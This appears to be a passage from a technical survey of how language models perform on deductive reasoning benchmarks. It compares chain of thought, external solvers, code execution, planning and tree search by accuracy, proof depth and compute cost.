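| Gemma3-27B | 80.5% → 88.8% | 98.8% → 89.6% | 89.0% → 80.7% |
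| GPT-5-nano | 98.8% → 45.0% | 99.6% → 59.0% | 98.0% → 74.0% |

The four strongest models no longer show the large gains from solvers seen in 2023. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 using chain of thought scored 99.6% on ProofWriter, higher than any of the solver pipelines. Three of those pipelines scored exactly 98.66%, so the remaining errors may come more from the parts they share than from the individual models.

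GPT-5-nano solved nearly every problem by reasoning in English, but did far worse when it had to write formulas for a solver. Small versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed completely because they attempted the problems directly instead of translating them as instructed. Translating was harder for these models than solving the problems themselves, although supporters of solvers often assume it is easier.

Most solver errors came from defining the same predicate twice, while chain-of-thought errors usually came from a single bad step. In one ProofWriter problem, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly deduced that Bob was green, then assumed that a person has only one colour and concluded that he wasn't white. Nothing in the theory rules out his being both green and white, so the right answer was Unknown.

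Wang, Seggoju and Paschke then generated harder problems. On those with up to five steps, the two methods scored within a point of each other. The solver pipeline scored 84.0% to chain of thought's 78.7% at six to nine steps, and 73.7% to 59.3% at 14 to 17. When they added more irrelevant rules to the six-to-nine-step problems, chain of thought's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0%, while the solver pipeline's fell only from 86.7% to 83.7%.

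They also had four language models classify 169 of GPT-5's failed chains. About 76% contained a reasoning error, such as an invalid inference or a misread premise, and 18% contained an invented fact. The rest were empty or incoherent. Invented facts caused about half the failures on the shallowest problems but only 5% on the deepest.

A solver's deductions are as sound at 17 steps as at one, so the pipeline's own drop from 96.0% on the easiest problems must come mainly from translation. Longer problems give the model more chances to name something inconsistently or apply a rule to the wrong thing. The errors follow the pattern Olausson and colleagues found. On the deepest problems, the pipeline was right on 98% of the goals whose answer was "uncertain", but on only 58% of the true ones and 56% of the false ones.

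The solver's advantage on these problems is probably larger than it would be on ordinary text. The experimenters built each problem as a set of formulas and then had a model turn it into English, so they knew a clean translation existed. They describe the gain as an upper bound.

### Programs that the model writes itself

In these pipelines, the developers choose the solver. A model that can run code can instead write a program for the problem it is given. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested how much this helps as problems get deeper. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, which means unlike the training data.

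The task is to reconstruct a hidden function that turns a string of bits into a single bit. The function has many terms. Each term is on when four particular bits are all 1, and the output is 1 when an odd number of terms are on. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 example inputs with their outputs, and has to find the next term. The depth is the number of known terms. The model must work out what the known terms contribute to each output, cancel that contribution, and find which bits explain the rest. A random guess succeeds once in 220 tries.

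| Known terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Without code, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 failed at least 97% of the time once there were 127 known terms. With code, their error rates stayed below 5% even with 255 terms, excluding four Sol attempts that ended in server errors. Small Qwen3 models also improved a lot with code, although those without reasoning training still became less accurate as depth increased.

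Koplow and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from running the code or from writing it. They let two small reasoning models solve a step with a working program, left that program in the conversation, and then switched off code execution for the next step. Accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help. The models had a correct method available but couldn't reliably carry it out without running code.

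Unlike deduction over a stated theory, this task requires the model to infer a new rule from examples. It also involves no translation, since the model receives bits and logical clauses. The long Prolog problems that reasoning models struggled with need no translation either, and a Prolog interpreter could run them directly. When a problem is already in formal notation, there is little reason to make a model work through a long calculation in words.

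### When the translation fails

Zhao and colleagues tried the solver approach on EntailmentBank as an alternative to LEAP. They used a T5 model, trained on sentences paired with formulas, to translate every statement into first-order logic, but the translation failed. Some formulas had syntax errors and others left out part of the sentence. "Driving is a kind of skill" became a garbled formula about driving and a vehicle, with no mention of skill. Names were also inconsistent between formulas. If one formula about Max used "lempus" and another "lempuses", the prover would treat them as unrelated categories and the proof would fail. Zhao and colleagues concluded that reasoning systems need to work directly with natural language.

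That conclusion now looks too strong for plainly worded problems. The best models translate ProofWriter and PrOntoQA almost perfectly in a single attempt, and Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, comes close. Inconsistent naming is still a problem in long theories, but a program could catch some of it, for example by flagging a predicate that appears in only one formula.

Better translation would not be enough for EntailmentBank, because many of its proofs aren't strictly valid. One of its premises is that an animal's shell is usually hard. Translating this as "every shell is hard" overstates it, but keeping the "usually" prevents the prover from concluding that any particular shell is hard. Ambiguous sentences are also difficult to translate. "Every student read a book" may or may not mean that they all read the same one, and the translator has to pick a reading before the prover can start.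 Wang, Seggoju and Paschke used only clear, simply worded problems, and they leave open whether ambiguous language would hurt solvers more than chains of thought.

A model can fill gaps in a theory by adding premises. Adding "Harry is a person" would be harmless and would have made the proof about *Walden* work. But adding "Nobody has two colours" would have let a prover repeat Claude's mistake about Bob in a valid proof. A solver at least requires such an assumption to be written as a formula, which a reader can find and reject.

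## Does planning help more as proofs get deeper?

In theory, planning should help more with deeper proofs, because they usually have more points where the model must choose between possible next steps, and a wrong choice early on can waste every step that follows. Zhao and colleagues tested this most directly by running LEAP on PrOntoQA problems with invented categories at depths of one, three and five. GPT-3.5 selected the facts and drew the conclusions.

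### LEAP at three depths

The table gives label accuracy on 100 problems at each depth.

| Method | One hop | Three hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Selection-inference | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Planning | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Planning, retrained verifier | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Selection-inference does as well as planning at one hop, but it scores lower than plain chain of thought at three hops. At five hops, it scores barely above the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing on these true-or-false questions.

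Planning's lead over selection-inference grows with proof depth, from zero at one hop to 16 points at three hops and 17 at five (20 with the retrained verifier). Looking ahead probably explains much of this, although LEAP also considers several selections at each step, while selection-inference takes only one.

Planning's lead over chain of thought shrinks as proofs get deeper, from 15 or 16 points at one hop to nine at three and four or seven at five. Chain of thought got 24 one-hop problems and 34 five-hop problems wrong, while planning with the retrained verifier got 9 and 27 wrong. Foresight can't explain much of the lead at one hop, because selection-inference scored just as well there without planning ahead.

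The samples are too small to show how planning's lead over chain of thought changes with proof depth. At five hops, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.75 for chain of thought and from 0.64 to 0.82 for planning with the retrained verifier, so the seven-point lead could be due to chance. The drop in the lead from 15 points to seven could also be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 16 points either way if the samples are independent. The results don't suggest that the lead grows with depth, but they don't rule out modest growth.

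The trend also depends on how the planner scores simulated conclusions. Many false goals in PrOntoQA contradict the theory, so Zhao and colleagues had the planner reward conclusions that contradicted the goal as well as ones that established it. When they rewarded only conclusions that established the goal, planning with the original verifier scored 0.88 at one hop, 0.79 at three and 0.74 at five. It then led chain of thought by 12, 7 and 8 points respectively, which is closer to flat. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 invented more false conclusions on deeper problems, and that some of these scored highly because they contradicted the goal.

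LEAP's short roll-outs may be another reason it gained so little at five hops. When the program scores a selection at the start of a five-hop proof, its simulation stops one step short of the goal. Because the categories are invented, the verifier then has almost no basis for choosing at the first fork. In a three-hop proof, a roll-out of the same length can reach the goal. Longer roll-outs would cover more of the proof, but GPT-3.5 could make something up at each extra step.

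### A gain with nothing ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the small T5 version of LEAP on QASC, a set of science questions with eight answer choices each. They supplied the two facts needed for each question, so the system had to draw only one conclusion and had no facts to select. Planning still raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.84, and the retrained verifier raised it to 0.85.

A problem with a single deduction has no distant dead ends to avoid, so planning must have helped in some other way. Without planning, LEAP doesn't use the goal to rank conclusions. Part of its gain from planning may therefore come from favouring conclusions that lead towards the goal, which is useful at any depth.

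### A larger model without a planner

In a multiple-choice version of EntailmentBank, each question offers four statements, only one of which follows from the theory. LEAP tries to prove all four and picks the one with the highest proof score. Zhao and colleagues compared it with GPT-3, which has about 175 times as many parameters.

| System | No distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP without planning | 0.46 | 0.29 |
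| LEAP with planning | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| LEAP with planning and retrained verifier | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3, no worked examples | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3, five worked examples | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3, chain of thought | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Planning made LEAP, a very small system, much better, but GPT-3, a large model, did better still with a few examples in its prompt, and distractors didn't affect it. LEAP was first trained only on theories without distractors. After training on theories with distractors, it reached 0.80 on the harder version, still well below GPT-3.

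The result is weaker evidence for chain of thought than it looks, because writing out the reasoning raised GPT-3's score by only a point or two over naming the answer directly. The wrong options may also have been easy to reject. In a question about why stars seem to move, one option was that the Earth's horizon causes stars "to occur in new york night", which a model that knows ordinary English could discard without a proof. Zhao and colleagues don't break these scores down by depth, and the proofs average only 3.3 steps, so the test is better evidence about model size than about long proofs. The PrOntoQA comparison is fairer because every method there used a model of the same generation.

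### LAMBADA's lead

LAMBADA searches too, but backward from the goal. With PaLM 540B, Kazemi and colleagues found these improvements on the deepest problems, which need up to five hops:

| Test set | Over chain of thought | Over selection-inference |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, including Unknown goals | 44% | 56% |
| PrOntoQA | 37% | 113% |

These improvements are relative, so a rise from 50% to 72% accuracy would count as a 44% improvement. The 113% improvement is so large partly because selection-inference did very badly on five-hop PrOntoQA.

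On PrOntoQA, LAMBADA's advantage was greatest on the deeper problems, unlike LEAP's lead over chain of thought. One likely reason is that LAMBADA follows each line of sub-goals until it succeeds, fails or reaches a depth limit equal to the number of hops the problem needs, so it never evaluates a branch from a simulation that stops halfway. But LAMBADA also differs from LEAP in its direction of reasoning and its language model, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of a full search.

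ProofWriter without the Unknown goals is an exception, because chain of thought was competitive with LAMBADA there and lost little accuracy as depth increased. But most of the chains behind its right answers were faulty, which label accuracy doesn't show. In 48% of the chains that Kazemi and colleagues checked, the model had invented a fact or rule, usually one that gave it a shortcut to the right answer. Such shortcuts were possible because in 9.2% of the problems that needed at least one hop, a rule's conclusion matched the goal exactly, and 98.9% of those goals were provable. A shortcut of this kind turns a five-step problem into a one-step problem, so a right answer reached that way is little evidence that the model can handle deep proofs.

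### A plan that avoids the forks

MatrixCoT, a more recent system, keeps its accuracy almost level as proofs get deeper. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) present it in *Matrix as Plan*. It uses only prompts, with no outside solver. The model first translates the problem into logical notation. It then writes a numbered list of steps and a grid of zeros and ones, where a 1 in row *i*, column *j* means step *i* must come before step *j*. It carries out the steps in an order the grid allows, reviews the record of what it did, and corrects the plan if it finds a fault.

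Chen, Li and colleagues tested a planning method that uses a grid and a review and correction step, running it with DeepSeek-V3, a general model, on ProofWriter problems of depth zero to five. The model's accuracy with this method stayed between about 84% and 90%, while the methods they compared it with became much less accurate on deeper problems. In a separate test, removing the grid lowered average accuracy by about nine percentage points. Removing the review and correction lowered it by five or six points, with a greater effect on long or branching problems.

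However, the plan doesn't look ahead in LEAP's sense. MatrixCoT's prompt includes a sample plan for deciding whether Gary is red. Its steps are to load the facts and rules, apply the rules until nothing new follows, and check whether "Gary is red" or its opposite is among the results. A model following this plan doesn't have to pick out promising branches, because it follows them all. That is practical on ProofWriter, where few conclusions follow from each theory. The steady accuracy across proof depths is good evidence that exhaustive forward chaining works on small theories, but it doesn't show whether a planner would choose well when there are too many branches to follow.

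The comparison also used DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, which got 62.5% on ProofWriter with an ordinary chain of thought and 92.5% with MatrixCoT. The 92.5% is higher than its score at any single depth, so the breakdown by depth must come from a different set of problems or a different run. In the tests by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 96.9% on the five-hop problems with an ordinary chain of thought. At these depths, training the model to reason has worked at least as well as giving it a plan.

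### Long proofs with no forks

If deep proofs are hard because they have many forks, a deep proof without forks should be easy. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim tested this with ProLong, a set of 2,400 problems they introduced in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*.

They give an everyday example of such a problem. An employee may use a computer system if she is approved for it and has finished security training. Approval requires that the system is authorized and she is verified. Verification requires a background check, which requires a confirmed identity. The question is whether Alice can use the HR portal. The real problems have the same form but use meaningless letters, and the order of names changes between rules, so a rule about X and Y may depend on another about Y and X.

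Exactly one rule can establish each conclusion, so someone working backward from the question never has to choose between rules or backtrack. The problems also contain no negation or circular rules. Each program has one provable query and one that the researchers made unprovable by altering a single fact it needs, so guessing is right half the time.

Depth here means the longest path through the proof. A rule often has two or more conditions, each with its own sub-proof, so the total work grows much faster than the depth.

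| Depth | Rules (median) | Facts (median) | Input tokens (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |

A provable query depends on every rule in its program. At depth 20, the model must carry out about 1,800 rule applications, compared with five in a five-hop PrOntoQA proof. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves the largest problems in less than half a second.

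All eight reasoning models did very well on shallow problems, so they could evidently read the notation. Most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, got much worse between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate until depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20.

Rare errors are enough to produce a decline like this. If a model applied each rule correctly 99.9% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would get through the 95 rules of a typical depth-ten problem about 91% of the time, but through 1,820 rules only 16% of the time. Looking ahead wouldn't improve those odds, because the model has no alternatives to compare.

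### Stopping early and answering "unprovable"

The Qwen models could output up to 82,000 tokens, and the other models up to 64,000. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B often reached the limit before giving an answer, even at depth ten, where the input was only about 2,500 tokens. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might have raised some scores.

The limit doesn't explain most of the failures, though. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, so they had room to continue when they gave their answers. Their outputs grew only slightly even as the problems became far larger. An output of 20,000 tokens at depth 20 allows about 11 tokens per rule, which is hardly enough to write out each step.

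Beyond depth ten, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 shifted strongly towards answering "unprovable", and GPT-5.5 did so more mildly. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, usually because it wrongly claimed that the program didn't support some condition. It also rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its accuracy was therefore close to 50% because it rejected nearly every query, not because it guessed at random.

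A proof needs every condition to hold, so if the model overlooks one fact among thousands, the sub-goal that depends on it fails, and so does everything above it. LINC had a similar weakness when its translations left out a premise.

### Depth or input length?

Deeper ProLong problems also have much longer text, so the models might be struggling with the length of the text rather than the depth of the proof. In the main results, depth and input length have a correlation of 0.97. A statistical model fitted to those results for four of the language models attributed nearly all the decline in performance to length, but it couldn't reliably separate the two effects because depth and length were so highly correlated.

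Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore wrote 50 new programs and asked about conclusions at several depths within each one, so that only the depth of the question changed and not the text. In the example about Alice, they might ask whether she can use the portal, and separately whether she is verified. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models on 600 such questions.

| Depth | Program grows with depth | Same programs at every depth |
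|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

A question at depth zero only requires the model to find a fact. Accuracy on these questions fell by almost 14 points when the typical program grew from 133 tokens to about 2,600. Accuracy fell another 17 points from depth zero to depth ten when the programs were held constant. A statistical model fitted to these results found that program length and depth had effects of similar size, with the effect of length slightly larger.

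The extra text made the input longer and also added distractors, since a shallow question here needs only a small part of the program, while a provable query in the main test set needs every rule. Deeper questions also need more rules in total, so the effect of depth includes both the number of steps and the length of the longest path.

A planner that compares branches addresses neither cause, because neither involves a choice between branches. Giving the model a short extract for each step, as selection-inference and LAMBADA do, might help more, although choosing the right extract from thousands of sentences would itself be difficult. Letting the model run code greatly reduced the decline with depth in the tests by Koplow and colleagues.

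### Forks still do damage

ProLong shows that length alone can make a model fail, but it doesn't show that forks no longer cause failures. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) varies the number of branches at a fork and, separately, how far ahead a model must look to choose the right one. Its problems include proofs in ordinary language.

When a fork's consequences were far enough away, reasoning models could no longer work out which branch to take. With two or four branches, their accuracy still stayed above zero however far ahead they had to look. The paper attributes this to guessing, since a random choice is right half the time with two branches and a quarter of the time with four.

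Looking ahead ought to help in these conditions, but the paper tested models without a planner, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a planner would recover. The planner would need roll-outs long enough to reach the goal and a verifier that recognizes the goal when they do. LEAP's roll-outs are too short for the harder cases, and the effect of longer ones there is still unknown.

Many problems combine long proofs with irrelevant material. *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on proofs about invented categories, with depths from 3 to 11 and 100 problems at each depth. Rules could include "and" and "or", and each problem had as many irrelevant premises as its proof had levels. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate model tested, fell to 62% on the hardest problems even in its reasoning mode.

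Fu and colleagues also had a smaller model break each answer into separate statements, then used a program to check how deep each valid one was. At depth 11, Claude Opus 4.5 reached an average depth of 10.3. It had usually derived nearly everything it needed, so it doesn't seem to have taken a wrong branch early and stayed on it. With its reasoning mode off, it reached only 7.8. This fits Arkoudas and Batzoglou's finding that good strategies failed because of faulty steps.

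Training on long proofs may matter more than model size. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (May 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a collection of generated logic problems, and reports results for six large models at depths from four to 32. GPT-4o was close to random by depth eight and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The reasoning models stayed accurate to greater depths but also declined. At depth 28, a four-billion-parameter model trained on these problems by reinforcement learning still got 40% right. Of the six large models, only Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times bigger, did as well. Individual scores are imprecise because there were 30 problems at each depth, and the small model had the advantage of training on the same kind of problem.

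### Newer models on problems full of choices

Such results go out of date quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports two rounds of tests on puzzles that require a lot of search. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each tried 200 puzzles from each of three sets and solved none. In October, three newer models tried the first 50 from each set.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake | Maze-Hard |
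|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% |

The models had no worked examples or separate planner. In many of the Sudoku failures, the model gave no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 puzzles, and the other two models' runs ended in provider errors on six and 11. When Claude did answer, it was usually right.

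Sudoku and mazes aren't deductions from a theory in English, but a bad choice in either can cause failure many steps later, the difficulty planners were meant to address. Models went from solving none of the hard Sudokus to solving more than half in six months, so the ProLong scores also look provisional, since the models in that test came out between February and April 2026. The mazes remained hard for all three newer models.

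## What does each method cost, and does the gain survive an equal budget?

Looking ahead multiplies the work at every step of a proof. If a planner does a hundred times as much work as a single chain of thought, a fair comparison would let chain of thought do the same amount of work, for example by sampling many chains and taking a vote.

### What LEAP's roll-outs cost

LEAP performs three operations: selecting sentences, drawing a conclusion, and verifying the conclusion against the goal. Zhao and colleagues worked out how many of these it needs for each step of a proof when its buffer holds B partial proofs and each roll-out lasts D steps:

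1. Without planning, LEAP performs each operation once per partial proof, which makes 3B operations.
2. To plan its selections, it considers B candidates for each of the B partial proofs and simulates D further steps for each candidate. Every simulated step takes three operations, so this adds 3B²D.
3. To plan its conclusions, it does the same again, which adds another 3B²D.

Planning raises the total number of operations from 3B to 3B + 6B²D, which is 1 + 2BD times as many. With B = 5 and D = 2, the total rises from 15 to 315, a factor of 21.

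The measured difference was smaller because the system ran many operations in parallel. With small T5 models, an EntailmentBank problem took 2.8 seconds without planning and 31 seconds with it, about 11 times as long. Running operations in parallel can't remove the whole delay, since each step of a roll-out needs the result of the step before. Planning increases the number of sequential operations in a proof step from 3 to 3 + 6D, which is 15 when D = 2, so the planner would still be about five times slower on unlimited hardware.

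The factor of 21 may also be too low. It assumes two-step roll-outs throughout, but Zhao and colleagues list three steps for selections in their settings. That raises the count to 390 operations, 26 times as many as without planning. The version without planning already uses a fair amount of compute because it keeps five partial proofs. A system that followed a single path would need only three operations per step, so planning takes 105 times as many operations as the simplest version of LEAP, or 130 times as many with the longer roll-outs.

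Some of this computation probably made very little difference. The AUROC hardly changed in a pilot test with buffer sizes of 2, 3, 5 and 10. A buffer of two requires 54 operations per step, compared with 315 for a buffer of five.

With GPT-3.5, each selection and each deduction takes a call to a large model. With five partial proofs, five candidate selections for each and three-step roll-outs, planning the selections alone could take 150 calls per proof step (5 × 5 × 3 × 2). Chain of thought uses one call for the whole problem.

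### Counting calls

On the version of ProofWriter that includes Unknown goals, Kazemi and colleagues found that LAMBADA made 3.8 times fewer calls than selection-inference at depth one and 11.8 times fewer at depth five. They acknowledge that it still makes many more calls than chain of thought.

On the wumpus problem, LAMBADA makes 18 calls if it takes no wrong turns. It works through four goals, from "Max is bright" back to "Max is a wumpus". Checking each goal against the only fact takes two calls, one to pick the fact and one to test it, for a total of eight. One more call lists what every rule concludes. Each of the three rules in the proof then takes three calls, one to match the rule to the goal, one to break the goal down, and one to compare signs.

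Selection-inference needs three rounds on the same problem. If the model writes down its selection, each round takes two calls, for a total of six. But the original design scores every sentence in the theory each time it picks one. If each score counts as a call, the three rounds take 13, 15 and 17 calls, for a total of 45. The number rises because the theory gains a sentence every round. This count would help explain why selection-inference appears to need so much compute, and why the gap widens with depth.

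Scoring one short sentence takes much less compute than writing a whole proof, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how much compute a method uses.

### Tokens, time and money

Li (2025), in *Chain-in-Tree*, measured several kinds of cost. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on 100 competition mathematics problems from MATH500. The last row is Li's own method, which lets the search branch only at some steps.

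| Method | Tokens written | Model calls | Total hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 78,100 | 100 | 1.61 | 79% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 594,500 | 1,266 | 20.96 | 87% |
| Tree of Thoughts with Chain-in-Tree | 125,500 | 253 | 4.57 | 86% |

Tree of Thoughts used 7.6 times as many tokens as chain of thought and took 13 times as long, almost 13 minutes per problem instead of one. On the easier GSM8K problems, it used 1.6 times as many tokens and took 2.3 times as long, but accuracy rose only from 96% to 98%, a difference of two problems.

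The token and call counts in the table cover only the model that proposes steps. The hours also include scoring those steps, which can take most of the time. When Llama-3-8B ran Tree of Thoughts on GSM8K, it spent 0.89 hours proposing steps and about six hours scoring them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the compute used for evaluation separately from the compute used for generation. It warns that two searches can return the same number of finished solutions after very different amounts of computation.

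Waiting time also depends on whether calls have to run one after another. Twenty sampled chains can run at the same time, so a vote over them takes about as long as the slowest chain. In LAMBADA, one call has to reduce the goal "Max is a lempus" to the sub-goal "Max is a rompus" before another can look for a way to prove that sub-goal. Kazemi and colleagues list these sequential calls as a limitation, because models usually handle calls faster in batches.

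Caching can reduce the computation needed for repeated calls. A transformer stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token it has processed. If two prompts begin with the same text, the second call can reuse the stored results for that part. Suppose a search makes 150 calls, each with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions and theory followed by 30 tokens of its own. Caching would cut the input tokens the model processes from 154,500 to 5,500. It saves more on branches of a search tree, which share a lot of text, than on unrelated prompts. It would save less on LEAP's deduction calls, which contain only the selected sentences and perhaps some worked examples.

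Providers usually charge in proportion to the number of input and output tokens, so the user pays each time a search resends the same text, unless the provider discounts cached input. In Li's test of ten Blocksworld problems on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RAP used nearly two million input tokens and fewer than 200,000 output tokens, cost $8.86, and solved five problems. A single chain of reasoning and actions cost $0.55 and solved two.

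### The same budget spent on more chains

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared self-consistency with other prompting strategies at equal budgets, including Plan-and-Solve and a method in which several copies of a model debate each other. Self-consistency consistently beat the other strategies on five datasets and used much less of the budget. According to *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which repeats part of that work, the budget covered input and output tokens and was limited to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens.

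That result is weaker evidence about tree search, because the comparison with Tree of Thoughts used the Game of 24 instead. The game is unusually favourable to search, since single chains of thought rarely solve it and a vote among them therefore has few correct answers to count.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* tested Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises its own work and tries again. Both did worse than repeated sampling with the same token budget, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The paper also cites a study in which a trained verifier did better than majority voting with a 7-billion-parameter model, so using part of the budget to judge answers can help if the judge is good enough.

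Several short attempts can also compete with one long chain. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes machine-checkable mathematical proofs. The model used nine to ten times as many tokens per attempt in its reasoning mode. At roughly equal token counts, an ensemble of short attempts was competitive with the reasoning mode and often did better. The long chains also took more computation per token, because each new token attends to all the text before it and the model can't write the parts of one chain in parallel. Using several short attempts suits formal proofs particularly well, since a checker can pick out any attempt that works.

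Another use for the budget is a better model. Wei and colleagues report in their survey of tree search that small models with search can rival larger models without it, but Li's GSM8K results show that search on a small model can take much longer. Llama-3-8B with Tree of Thoughts took 6.9 hours to reach 79%. Qwen3-32B, writing one chain per problem, took just under an hour to reach 96%, on a different but broadly similar graphics card.

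### When the budget is small

*Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found that two forms of tree search failed in opposite ways when given between 3,000 and 10,000 output tokens per problem. The tests used Llama models with about three and eight billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH500.

DPTS, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, needs many roll-outs before its estimates of each branch become reliable. With 3,000 tokens, it often ran out before finishing one solution, and the eight-billion-parameter model produced no answer on 74% of the MATH500 problems. With the smaller model, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 23.4% at the lowest token budget to 45.5% at the highest.

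SSDP merges branches that look similar and permanently discards the unexplored parts of the branches it merges away. It usually found an answer sooner on MATH500, but it used about 2,000 tokens per problem whether its budget was 3,000 or 10,000. On GSM8K with the smaller model, it ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems and got about 24% right. Mahila and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents different lines of reasoning too similarly, so SSDP merges steps it should keep apart.

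The study had no self-consistency baseline, so it doesn't show whether either search was more accurate than self-consistency with the same number of tokens. Li's results give some reason to doubt it. With Llama-3-8B, an ordinary chain of thought used about 200 tokens per GSM8K problem and got 68% right. SSDP got 57% with the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. The samples and prompts were different, so the accuracies aren't strictly comparable, but a budget of 3,000 tokens would be enough for a vote over about 15 chains of 200 tokens each.

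### Branching only when it might help

Zhao and colleagues called the extra computation LEAP's main limitation and suggested a system that learns when planning is worthwhile. Later work has tried this with other forms of tree search.

Chain-in-Tree generates one candidate for the next step and asks a model to rate, from 1 to 4, how unavoidable that step is. If the rating is high, the program accepts the step without branching. Otherwise it branches as usual, counting that step as one of the branches, so it never proposes more steps than the ordinary search would. On the wumpus problem, it should branch at the choice between "tumpus" and "rompus" and then go straight from "rompus" to "lempus" to "bright".

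Li reports that this reduced tokens, calls and running time by 75 to 85% on GSM8K and MATH500, usually with little loss of accuracy. But when Llama-3-8B ran Tree of Thoughts on MATH500 and Qwen3-32B rated the steps, total time fell by only 40%. When Llama rated its own steps, accuracy fell from 39% to 27%, below the 34% it reached with a plain chain of thought. A model that rates steps poorly approves too many of them, and the search then follows a single path that may be wrong.

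Another version samples several next steps and branches only if they disagree. One implementation cost more than ordinary search in four of 14 settings because a few problems produced very deep or wide trees. In Blocksworld, branching only on disagreement cut RAP's cost from $8.86 to $1.67, but the system then solved only two of the ten problems, no more than the single chain. The rating version solved four and cost $6.97.

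Agreement between samples is an especially risky signal for deduction, because a model may produce the same wrong branch nearly every time. If most samples contain the step "Max is a tumpus", a program that branches only when samples disagree will take that step too and reach a dead end.

*Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DST, a system that trains a small separate predictor to decide when to generate alternative steps. The predictor reads the language model's internal activations after each proposed step and estimates how likely that step is to lead to a correct answer. If the estimate is above a threshold, DST accepts the step without generating alternatives. Otherwise, it generates more candidates and keeps the best. The method works only with models whose internal activations the user can access.

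Gao and colleagues report that DST uses 26 to 75% fewer tokens than ordinary Tree of Thoughts. One of their test sets, BoardgameQA, has logic problems whose rules can conflict. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens per problem in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 34.0% (4,425) | 31.5% (4,501) | 33.0% (5,311) |
| Tree of Thoughts | 42.0% (18,645) | 41.5% (19,505) | 39.0% (22,235) |
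| DST | 46.0% (8,985) | 45.5% (8,808) | 38.0% (10,529) |

DST used about twice as many tokens as a single chain, and Tree of Thoughts about four times as many. Gao and colleagues didn't test a vote over two to four chains, which would have used about as many tokens as these methods. It might not have helped much, though, because voting only works when single chains do better than guessing, and on these problems, which have three possible answers, they didn't. So the larger budget may not fully explain the gain from search.

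DST also had the advantage of training, which the token counts leave out. Gao and colleagues trained its predictor on 20 BoardgameQA problems with known answers, from which they generated 2,400 reasoning trees. Tree of Thoughts gained six to ten points without such training, so it is better evidence that search itself helps.

### Which deduction tests controlled for cost

The early tests on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter mostly ignored cost when they compared accuracy.

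| System | Accuracy compared with | Equal budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference | One chain of thought | No |
| LAMBADA | One chain of thought; selection-inference | No |
| LEAP | One chain of thought; selection-inference; LEAP without planning | No |
| RAP | One chain of thought; a vote over 20 chains | Partly |

Hao and colleagues came closest to an equal-budget comparison when they tested 20 iterations of RAP's search against a vote over 20 chains. The vote achieved about a third of RAP's gain in label accuracy over a single chain. The budgets still weren't equal, because each RAP iteration proposes several steps, scores them and then simulates a path to the end, which takes more computation than writing one chain.

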